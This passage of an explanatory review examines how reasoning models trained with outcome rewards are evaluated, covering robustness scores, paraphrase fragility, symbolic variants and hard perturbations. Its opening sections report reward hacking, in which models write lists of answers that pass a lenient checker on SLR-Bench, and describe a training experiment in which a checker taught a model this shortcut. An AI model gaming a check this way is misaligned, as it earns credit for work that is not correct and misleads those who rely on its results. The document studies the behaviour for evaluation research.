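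Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to RLVR-trained reasoning models, because the models they class as not RLVR-trained wrote none. Failure to find the rule can't fully explain the shortcuts, since GPT-4o solved almost none of the hardest tasks and still wrote none. But the RLVR-trained and other models also differ in size, training data and how much they write before answering, and the classification of OpenAI's models is presumed. Two RLVR-trained models, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, also wrote no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training under the same set-up, wrote 13. This comparison is closer than most, but OLMo-3.1 was also worse at the easiest tasks, solving 81% against 99% for OLMo-3 32B.

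Helff and colleagues' classification of the Ministral models as reasoning models trained without RLVR looks doubtful. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the developer's report, the reasoning variants were trained first on worked examples, then with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual problems, and then with GRPO using a language model to grade the responses. The recipe comes from an earlier report, *Magistral* (2025), in which part of the reward depends on correctness, so this is RLVR in the usual sense. The "Instruct" variants had no such training, but they are not reasoning models. So whichever variants the study used, they weren't reasoning models trained without RLVR, the group needed to separate the effect of RLVR from the effect of long reasoning. Also, only 47% to 61% of the Ministral models' answers were syntactically valid, and an invalid answer can't pass either check.

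The same team's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* covers more models, including several from 2026. Only nine of its 56 entries have more than ten shortcuts, and eight of the nine are OpenAI models. Gemini 3 Flash solved 81% of all tasks without any shortcuts, and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote none either. The link with effort is also less clear here. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B wrote 4 shortcuts at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. Most reasoning models on the leaderboard rarely or never write lists, so RLVR alone doesn't seem enough to produce this behavior.

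### The same training with two checkers

Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which is the stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy for passing the original check and the other for passing the renamed check, and kept everything else the same. Throughout training, they scored both copies out of 10 on both checks.

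In the run that used the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept climbing while the score on the renamed check levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run that used the renamed check, the gap stayed close to zero.

The two copies had the same size, data and starting ability, so none of these can explain the difference. The experiment also measures the size of a proxy gain directly, which is rare. The model earned those 3.5 points of reward for answers that were no longer correct when the names changed.

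This evidence comes from one pair of runs with one small model, trained on the kind of task used to measure the gap. It shows that a checker that accepts lists can teach a model to write them. It doesn't show that GPT-5-mini learned the habit this way, since OpenAI hasn't published the model's training tasks. But it suggests why RLVR-trained models differ so much on the leaderboard. The difference may depend on whether the checkers in a model's training accepted something similar to a list, which could vary between developers. It's also unclear how far these findings extend beyond trains. Helff and colleagues leave open whether models take similar shortcuts in mathematics or causal reasoning.

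### What a robustness score adds to accuracy

The answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number, so there is no rule to run again on renamed objects. Researchers have to give the model the altered problem and compare its answer with its answer to the original. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) that the result mostly reflects how good the model is at the task.

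Nine open-weight models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 versions per question. The versions differed in phrasing, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output and meaningless noise, such as tabs instead of spaces. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. When labelling film reviews as positive or negative, for instance, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews.

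Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a baseline in which a model has an independent 97% chance of being right on each version. Such a model would be right on all 24 versions $0.97^{24}$ of the time, or 48%. The models did much better, but this isn't very surprising, because the baseline treats every question as equally hard. A model that always got 97 clear reviews right and three ambiguous ones wrong would be 97% accurate and perfectly consistent.

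The 92.4% figure also calls for caution. Average accuracy on the six datasets ranged from 45% to 97%, so much of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between datasets rather than differences between models. The prompts asked only for a final answer, which left out the long reasoning that RLVR encourages. The scoring also counted a model as robust if it gave the same wrong answer 24 times.

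A robustness score is therefore most useful for comparing models of equal accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their robustness scores were 78% and 56%. The same applies when comparing a model before and after training. The robustness score adds little information if it rises with accuracy in the usual proportion, but if it lags behind, the model may have learned something that depends on the wording.

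Results for individual questions can show changes that average accuracy misses, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases filtered for equal meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of the questions, the model was right on the original and wrong on most of the paraphrases, or the reverse.

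On GSM8K, every model scored lower on average across the paraphrases, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. The models may well benefit from having seen the original wording. Changes in meaning could also have lowered every model's score by a few points, since human annotators confirmed that a paraphrase kept the original meaning in only 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter filtering left their conclusions unchanged, which makes changes in meaning less likely to be the main cause.

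Strong models lose little accuracy when only the names in a problem change, but they can lose more when its substance changes. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), uninformative or misleading variable names lowered scores on advanced problems by a few points, whereas rewriting the core of the problem reduced the score of OpenAI's o3 from 51.5% to 38.6%.

### Paraphrases before and after training

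Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, measured the effect of paraphrases at several stages of training. They wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems and gave each model 16 attempts per paraphrase. They call a problem *fragile* if the model solved it in at least one wording but not in all three. The table orders their nine models by how many problems each solved at all.

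| Model | Solved in at least one wording (%) | Solved in all three (%) | Fragile, as share of those solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, base | 22 | 5 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, after GRPO | 45 | 20 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, imitation only | 46 | 21 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 53 | 26 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 55 | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 75 | 58 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 81 | 65 | 20 |
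| Qwen3-4B, released | 89 | 84 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, released | 90 | 87 | 3 |

Only one of these models had reinforcement learning. The released Qwen3 models of this size learned from larger models, first by imitating their solutions and then by matching their predictions on text the smaller model had written. So paraphrase consistency can improve greatly without any outcome reward. The DeepSeek model trained with GRPO was far more consistent than its base model, but no more consistent than the version Li and colleagues had trained by imitation. The GRPO model's developer had also trained it on example solutions first, so its improvement over the base model doesn't show how much GRPO contributed.

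Li and colleagues interpret the DeepSeek result as a sign that this GRPO training made right answers more likely without making them less dependent on wording. A simpler explanation may be that fragility depends on how many problems a model solves. In the table, fragility falls at every step as the share of solved problems rises, and the GRPO model is about as fragile as its share would predict.

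Much of this relation follows from the way the measure works. Suppose that wording makes no difference to a model and that it solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. The model has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts at one paraphrase, and an 18% chance of at least one success on each of the three paraphrases. Among such problems that the model solved at all, about 81% would look fragile. With a success rate of 20%, the figure drops to 8%. A rise in accuracy alone would therefore lower fragility after training, and only a larger or smaller fall than this would be evidence about the effect of wording.

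### Irrelevant details before and after training

Adding irrelevant material to a problem is usually a harder test than paraphrasing it. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put unrelated documents in front of AIME 2025 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7% to 81.3%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 82.7% to 60.0%. On average over 11 datasets, distractions written to resemble the question usually lowered scores more than random ones did.

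Training with outcome rewards seemed to help, raising Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 from 18.7% to 27.7% when the problems came with an unrelated document. However, both scores come from problems with distractions, so the model may have become better at mathematics without becoming better at ignoring the document. Lee and colleagues had also put distractions into the training problems, which ordinary RLVR doesn't do.

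*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what we need because it compares how much accuracy a model loses to irrelevant context before and after training. All four trained models started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Three were trained with existing methods that use helpful hints during reinforcement learning. The fourth was trained with the paper's own method, in which the model also writes misleading hints for itself and learns to solve the problem despite them.

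| Model | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks (%) | Accuracy lost on GSMIR | Average loss on three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2.96 | 10.46 |
| Scaf-GRPO (helpful hints) | 48.1 | 3.57 | 10.57 |
| SAGE (helpful hints) | 48.2 | 4.34 | 10.50 |
| InT (helpful hints) | 53.3 | 7.39 | 11.19 |
| Seirênes (misleading hints) | 58.0 | 3.05 | 8.06 |

GSMIR consists of mathematics word problems with irrelevant information added. InT gained 5.5 points on the ordinary benchmarks, but its loss on GSMIR more than doubled. Accuracy and robustness moved in opposite directions, which would justify a separate robustness score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training with helpful hints may make a model more likely to rely on whatever the prompt contains. Their method reduced the average loss but made no real difference on GSMIR.

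The comparison doesn't include a model trained with plain GRPO, so the increase on GSMIR may be due to the hints rather than the outcome reward. Zhang and colleagues also trained models with two methods closely related to GRPO that use no hints, and these models gained 4.3 and 5.9 points on the ordinary benchmarks. Testing them on GSMIR would show whether outcome rewards alone make a model easier to distract.

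## Same problem, new numbers

Unlike new names or wording, new numbers usually change a problem's answer. Researchers make a *symbolic variant* by replacing some of a problem's numbers with variables and then filling in new values. The original method still works on the variant, but a memorized answer is usually wrong. A lower score on the variants can therefore be a sign of recall. It can also come from ordinary mistakes or harder arithmetic, so a drop is hard to interpret until researchers have controlled for both.

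### Turning a problem into a template

In one AIME 2024 problem, Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four at random. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers come up, and the grand prize if all four do. The model has to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize, write it as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms, and give $m+n$.

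Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, replaced the 10 with a variable $X$ that can take any whole value from 10 to 20. The answer then has to be a formula. Of the possible draws, $3(X-4)(X-5)$ contain exactly two of Jen's numbers, $4(X-4)$ contain three and one contains all four. Only that last draw wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1 divided by the sum of the three counts, and

$$m+n = (3X-11)(X-4)+2$$

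With $X=10$ this gives 116, the original answer, and with $X=11$ it gives 156. A model that repeats a memorized 116 gets the second version wrong, while one that counts the winning draws can solve both.

Some variables have to change together. In a problem about two cyclists who ride towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, the first rides at $X$ miles per hour and the second at $30-X$. They meet $1.5X$ miles from the first cyclist's city, which is a whole number for every even $X$. Yao and colleagues derived and checked the formulas by hand. They made templates from 37 of the 40 problems in a set from the 2023 AMC, an easier American competition, and from 24 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 25 of the 30 in AIME 2025. Each template produced up to five variants.

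Some of these templates don't prevent recall. One problem asks for the angle between two lines, and the new slopes always give 45 degrees, as the original ones did. In another, a frog has a one-in-two chance of landing on a given number whatever the number is, so the requested answer is always 3. The allowed values also often include the original ones. One variable can only be 4, 9, 16, 25 or 36, and it is 4 in the original problem, so a full set of five variants includes the original. Judging by the number of questions, the AIME problems without a template also appear to have stayed in the test unchanged. These flaws would inflate the score of a model that relies on recall.

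Other templates make the problem harder. An alternating sum of cubes that ends with $18^3-17^3$ in the original can continue to $38^3-37^3$ in a variant. A model that adds the terms one by one must then get about twice as many right.

### Strict and loose scoring

Yao and colleagues score the variants in two ways. Suppose a template has $K$ variants and the model answers variant $k$ correctly in a share $p_k$ of its attempts. The smaller models had 16 attempts at each. Yao and colleagues repeatedly picked one attempt per variant at random and averaged the results, which on average gives

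$$\text{loose} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \qquad\qquad \text{strict} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

for each problem. The loose score is the average success rate, and the strict score is the chance of getting every variant right. Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score, on the grounds that a model that understands a problem should solve it whatever the values are.

However, the strict score also falls when a model makes occasional mistakes that have nothing to do with the values. If a model solves each problem, original or variant, with an independent probability of 0.8, it scores 80% on the originals but gets all five variants right only $0.8^5$ of the time, or 33%. That is a relative drop of 59%, even though the model has memorized nothing and the variants are no harder for it than the originals.

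The average score alone isn't enough to correct for this. A model that always solves half of the problems and solves the rest 60% of the time also averages 80%, but its strict score would be 54%. The right control is to give the model five attempts at each original problem and count how often all five are right. If this figure is also 33%, the new numbers made no difference. Yao and colleagues don't report this control, though 16 attempts at each original problem would be enough to calculate it.

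### Most of the drop comes from the scoring

Each cell in the table gives the score on the original problems, then the loose score on the variants, then the strict score, all in percent.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before reinforcement learning | 36.9 / 22.7 / 2.0 | 10.8 / 7.9 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 3.2 / 0.0 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3 / 49.9 / 28.9 | 15.8 / 13.4 / 4.3 | 10.0 / 7.4 / 1.2 |
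| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 / 72.0 / 57.0 | 41.5 / 39.0 / 23.9 | 24.0 / 23.4 / 15.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4 / 52.2 / 33.6 | 23.8 / 20.4 / 8.5 | 12.5 / 11.5 / 2.9 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 / 75.8 / 54.9 | 40.8 / 40.6 / 23.8 | 32.7 / 30.3 / 17.1 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 / 54.4 / 36.8 | 34.0 / 22.3 / 12.8 | 9.2 / 8.4 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before reinforcement learning | 33.4 / 27.4 / 3.1 | 8.8 / 7.9 / 2.3 | 3.5 / 2.8 / 0.0 |
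| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 / 85.7 / 69.8 | 51.7 / 50.9 / 29.8 | 37.3 / 32.2 / 21.2 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 / 73.9 / 51.5 | 55.6 / 46.9 / 29.2 | 26.5 / 25.2 / 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 / 99.2 / 96.4 | 86.8 / 82.3 / 73.7 | 81.5 / 75.2 / 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 / 98.6 / 93.6 | 84.1 / 80.1 / 69.5 | 82.6 / 75.7 / 61.6 |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 100.0 / 99.8 / 98.8 | 87.5 / 82.7 / 73.4 | 81.7 / 75.3 / 58.8 |
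| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 100.0 / 98.2 / 93.4 | 91.8 / 89.0 / 78.1 | 93.4 / 87.0 / 76.7 |

Yao and colleagues report that the scores of reinforcement-trained models dropped by an average of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These averages cover six 7B models and use strict scoring, which requires a model to get every variant of a problem right. One of the six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had no reinforcement learning. Without it, the averages are 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%. With loose scoring, which compares average success rates, the same five models dropped by only 10.5%, 14.1% and 10.3%, so most of the reported drop comes from strict scoring.

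Yao and colleagues conclude that some reinforcement-learning methods rely on superficial heuristics that fail when the numbers change. Measuring the gains from training is a more direct test of this claim. Oat-Zero-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the two trained 32B models started from Qwen2.5-32B. The next table shows how many points each trained model gained over its base model on the original problems and on the variants, with loose scoring.

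| Gain from training: originals / variants | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | +28.7 / +31.7 | +23.2 / +14.4 | +4.4 / +5.2 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | +58.9 / +58.3 | +42.9 / +43.0 | +33.8 / +29.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | +53.3 / +46.5 | +46.8 / +39.0 | +23.0 / +22.4 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, at least 83% of the gain carried over to the variants. The exception is Oat-Zero-7B on AIME 2024, where 62% carried over (14.4 of 23.2 points). This fits the evidence that its starting model had already seen some of the AIME 2024 problems. Recall of the original answers can't explain much of the gain in the other eight comparisons, but better answer formatting still could, especially since both starting models were base models.

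The four strongest models, all from 2025, had almost no drop on AMC 2023, but their loose scores on AIME 2025 were 6.3 to 6.9 points below their original scores. These four similar drops are weaker evidence than they look because the models all answered the same variants, and a few unusually hard ones could have lowered every score. The standard deviations that Yao and colleagues report measure only how much a score varies between attempts at the same questions, so they would look much the same if every variant were harder than its original.

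### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is older and uses easier problems. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K test questions and generated 50 variants of each, changing names and numbers. They checked that the original values met each template's conditions and gave the original answer, and they read ten random variants per template. They rechecked by hand any variant that fewer than two models answered correctly.

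Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and grouped the variants into 50 tests of 100 questions each. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the 50 variant scores. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. They suggested contamination as one reason, and hypothesized that language models of the time couldn't reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

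They also took the spread of the 50 scores as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance alone produces a spread like this. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points above the worst. The lower average on the variants is better evidence, if it isn't also due to chance.

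### Testing whether the drop is real

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models with the same questions. Their analysis had to deal with the fact that 50 variants of one question aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a model finds one question easy, it will probably find most of its variants easy too. They therefore fitted a *mixed model*, a regression that gives each question its own level of difficulty:

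$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that the language model correctly answers version $j$ of question $i$, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. $V_{ij}$ is 0 for the original and 1 for a variant. The random effect $u_i$ is positive for questions that are easier than average and negative for harder ones. $\beta_1$ is the effect of the variants after accounting for these differences in difficulty, and $e^{\beta_1}$ is the *odds ratio*, the factor by which the odds of success change when a variant replaces the original.

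For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the odds ratio was 0.23. If phi-2 solves a question half the time in its original form, its odds are 1 to 1. With new numbers, the odds fall to 0.23 to 1, a success rate of about 19%.

To measure uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the regression on 2,000 random resamples of the questions, keeping each question together with its variants. The change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in 8 of the 20 models. Testing 20 models makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance, and after a correction for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

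This weakens the claim that every model drops, but it doesn't show that the other drops were zero. Each model answered only 100 original questions, once each, so the test can miss a moderate effect. Drops of about 7 points were not significant for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but a drop of the same size was significant for gemma-2b. 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. So many drops would be unlikely if the originals and the variants were equally hard for these models. But all the models again answered the same questions, so the originals may just have had slightly easier numbers.

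### Larger numbers and harder arithmetic

The originals did tend to have smaller numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen ranges close to those in GSM8K, but Długosz and colleagues found a small, clearly significant shift towards larger numbers in the variants. To control for it, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in each question, so that each extra digit adds about 1:

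$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

A question that mentions \$23 and \$3 has $\gamma \approx 1.84$, while the same question with \$230 and \$30 has $\gamma \approx 3.84$. They then refitted the regression with $\gamma$ as an additional term. The table shows the eight models whose drop had been significant.

| Model | Change on variants (points) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | Still significant? |
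|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| gemma-2b | −7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |

Długosz and colleagues correctly write that number size accounts for significance in half of these cases, but it doesn't account for the whole drop. On the regression's logarithmic scale, accounting for number size removes about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini and less than a fifth for gemma-2b, whose result was only just significant to begin with. It removes almost none of the effect for three of the models in the upper half of the table.

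They also tested arithmetic more directly by asking the eight models to write a short Python function for each problem, which an interpreter ran. The models still had to work out which quantities to add or multiply, but the interpreter did the calculations. With the standard prompt, phi-2 had scored 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the variants. With the simpler of two code prompts, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants.

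So phi-2 could set up most of the variants correctly, and its 20-point drop wasn't a failure to understand the problems. Długosz and colleagues attribute the drop to weak arithmetic with larger numbers. That may not fully explain it, because a large effect remained after they controlled for number size. If the original worked solutions were in phi-2's training data, it could have reproduced the intermediate results from memory instead of calculating them. Phi-2 also left many questions blank, but only with the standard prompt.

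For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop was significant only with the standard prompt, whose examples have the wording common in GSM8K evaluations. Długosz and colleagues see no explanation for this other than patterns learned from training data, although they note that the results could reflect sensitivity to formatting.

All 20 models in the re-evaluation have 27 billion parameters or fewer and were among those that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested in 2024, so the results don't show how a 2026 model would do. The re-evaluation also covers only the main set of variants, not those with added steps or irrelevant details, where Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported larger drops. The original scores were also difficult to reproduce. For the same model and questions, the two studies' scores differ by up to 27 points, which Długosz and colleagues attribute mainly to changes in model versions.

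### GSM-Symbolic scores before and after training

Neither study of GSM-Symbolic compared models before and after outcome-rewarded training. Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, while testing a method for generating training problems. As a baseline, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems, once with GRPO and once with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. They rewarded only correct answers.

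| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (%) | Before | After PPO | After GRPO | After GRPO with added generated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.75 | 79.61 | 79.45 | 81.50 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 64.16 | 72.96 | 73.04 | 77.52 |
| GSM-Symbolic, one extra step | 49.98 | 61.12 | 61.54 | 65.58 |
| GSM-Symbolic, two extra steps | 23.48 | 32.16 | 32.64 | 35.40 |
| GSM-Plus | 50.67 | 54.25 | 55.08 | 61.38 |

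With GRPO, the model gained 9.7 points on GSM8K and 8.9 on GSM-Symbolic, so about nine tenths of the gain carried over to new names and numbers. PPO produced nearly the same result. The gains were about as large on the versions with extra steps. A model that had only learned the answers to particular problems wouldn't improve like this.

On GSM-Plus, the model gained only 4.4 points with GRPO and 3.6 with PPO. GSM-Plus also contains variants of GSM8K questions, but many change more than the numbers, for example by adding distractions or leaving out information. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to do a familiar kind of calculation more than its ability to notice when a problem calls for something else.

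The last column suggests that how far a gain carries over depends on the training problems. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini alter symbolic versions of the original problems and turn the results back into word problems. After training on about 6,000 of these and the 1,500 originals, the model gained 11.8 points on GSM8K, 13.4 on GSM-Symbolic and 10.7 on GSM-Plus. The reward was the same as before, so outcome rewards don't by themselves limit how far a gain carries over. We can't say how much of the improvement came from greater variety and how much from having five times as many problems.

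The larger Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with PPO on the original problems alone, improved more on the variants than on GSM8K. It gained 1.7 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on GSM-Symbolic and 4.8 on GSM-Plus. It already scored 85.4% on GSM8K, which left less room to improve.

Yeo and colleagues report one score per training method, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The GSM8K scores cover the benchmark's whole test set, while GSM-Symbolic is based on only 100 of its questions, which makes gains on the two benchmarks easier to compare than scores.

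### What a controlled drop would show

A well-controlled test would give the model as many attempts at the variants as at the originals, use new values of similar size, let a program do the arithmetic, and account for differences between questions in the analysis. If the model still did better on the originals, something about those exact numbers must have helped it. The natural explanation would be that it recalled the answer or steps from a published solution. Researchers would also have to show that the gap was smaller in the starting model before attributing it to outcome-rewarded training.

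Even then, a drop wouldn't show that the model lacks a sound procedure. A model may recall some answers and derive others, or use a remembered result to skip a calculation it could have done. After a 5-point drop from 80%, the model still solves 75% of problems whose answers it can't have stored in that form.

A score that doesn't drop is also limited evidence of understanding, because the original method solves every variant. A model can memorize the steps for the lottery problem, put 11 where the 10 used to be, and get the right answer without being able to tell when those steps no longer apply. To test whether it can tell, researchers have to change the problem so that the old steps give a wrong answer, as the MATH-Perturb benchmark does.

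## Small edits that call for a different method

A *hard perturbation* is a small edit to a problem that stops the original solution method from working. It can therefore expose a memorized method, which symbolic variants can't do because the same method still solves them.

### Editing competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still solves the simple version, which usually just has new numbers, but should fail on the hard version. Twelve doctoral students made the edits, changing as little text as possible while making sure the answer changed. A second annotator checked each answer.

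In one of the original problems, three people picked at random from a round table of ten give a presentation, and the model has to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people. Ten of these are consecutive, one for each choice of the middle person, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second must therefore sit in the middle. Of the $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ ordered picks, $10 \times 2 = 20$ meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36.

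Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly included the condition that all three had to sit in a row, but left out the order and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and three of its ten errors were of this kind.

This edit, though, adds a step to the old solution more than it replaces it. The old solution still gives the probability that the three people sit in a row, which is 1/12. The second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the new answer is 1/36.

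| Model | Original (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) | Errors on the hard set that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 10 of 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 13 of 92 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 5 of 77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 11 of 121 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 14 of 169 |
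| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 13 of 171 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 10 of 203 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 | 11 of 241 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 18 of 251 |

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, none newer than December 2024. All of them scored 5 to 32 points lower on the hard set than on the originals, and most lost much less on the simple set.

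### How much of the drop comes from the old method

Huang and colleagues also designed the hard versions to need more advanced skills than the originals, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for trial and error. We should therefore expect even a model that had memorized nothing to score lower on them.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to hard problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They estimated that memorization had caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With a sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure is about 22% to 61%. If the sample is typical, memorization explains about 22 of o1-mini's 56 failures of this kind, or 8 points of its 16-point drop. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 10 points of a 26-point drop.

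Their category of memorization also includes errors other than applying the old method. One hard problem asks for the smallest integer $n$ for which $\lfloor n^2/9 \rfloor - \lfloor n/3 \rfloor^2 = 2$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The original problem, with 4 and 2 in place of 9 and 3, asked for all such integers. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13 instead of just 10. It solved the new equation correctly but listed every solution, as the original problem had asked, so its error was not a failure to find a new method.

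Another experiment suggests that the old solutions were still useful. Huang and colleagues showed each model the original problem and its solution before giving it the hard version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 38.7% to 49.5%, compared with 40.9% when the example was a random problem from the same subject. The original solution helped more than a random one for 14 of the 15 models compared. But it seemed to mislead some models on some problems. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed without it, but failed 24 it had solved, though some answers would have changed on any second run.

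### Drifting back to the familiar problem

Edits that make a problem easier avoid part of the difficulty objection. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses such edits in many of the problems in its dataset, ReasoningTrap, which contains 84 altered problems from AIME and MATH-500 and 80 altered versions of ten well-known puzzles. One puzzle asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs of 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons, and the answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug. In another, based on Fibonacci's breeding rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One reasoning model treated this as temporary infertility and went back to the usual Fibonacci sequence.

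Jang and colleagues call this habit *reasoning rigidity*. To measure it, they split a reasoning trace into $p$ paragraphs and turned each paragraph $r_i$ into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then compared it with the embeddings of two reference solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem:

$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big]$$

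The bracket equals 1 if the paragraph is more similar to the original solution and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, $S$ is 60%. Jang and colleagues call $S$ the contamination ratio, though it doesn't measure whether test problems were in the training data. Accuracy hardly changed up to a ratio of about 40% and then fell sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong solutions, the ratio tended to rise over the trace.

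This measures how similar the text is, which is only a rough guide to method. A paragraph that mentions the usual approach to reject it may count as drift. A wrong solution is also likely to resemble the correct one less, whatever caused the error.

The table compares reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. Each cell gives the ordinary model's accuracy first, then the reasoning model's, in percent.

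| Ordinary / reasoning model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B | 45.8 / 42.5 | 40.9 / 34.8 | 30.2 / 38.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 43.4 / 29.6 | 47.1 / 30.6 | 67.7 / 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off / on | 42.7 / 20.8 | 53.5 / 23.3 | 64.5 / 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 45.6 / 39.7 | 47.0 / 38.0 | 54.0 / 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 52.2 / 46.1 | 49.8 / 48.0 | 65.9 / 65.6 |
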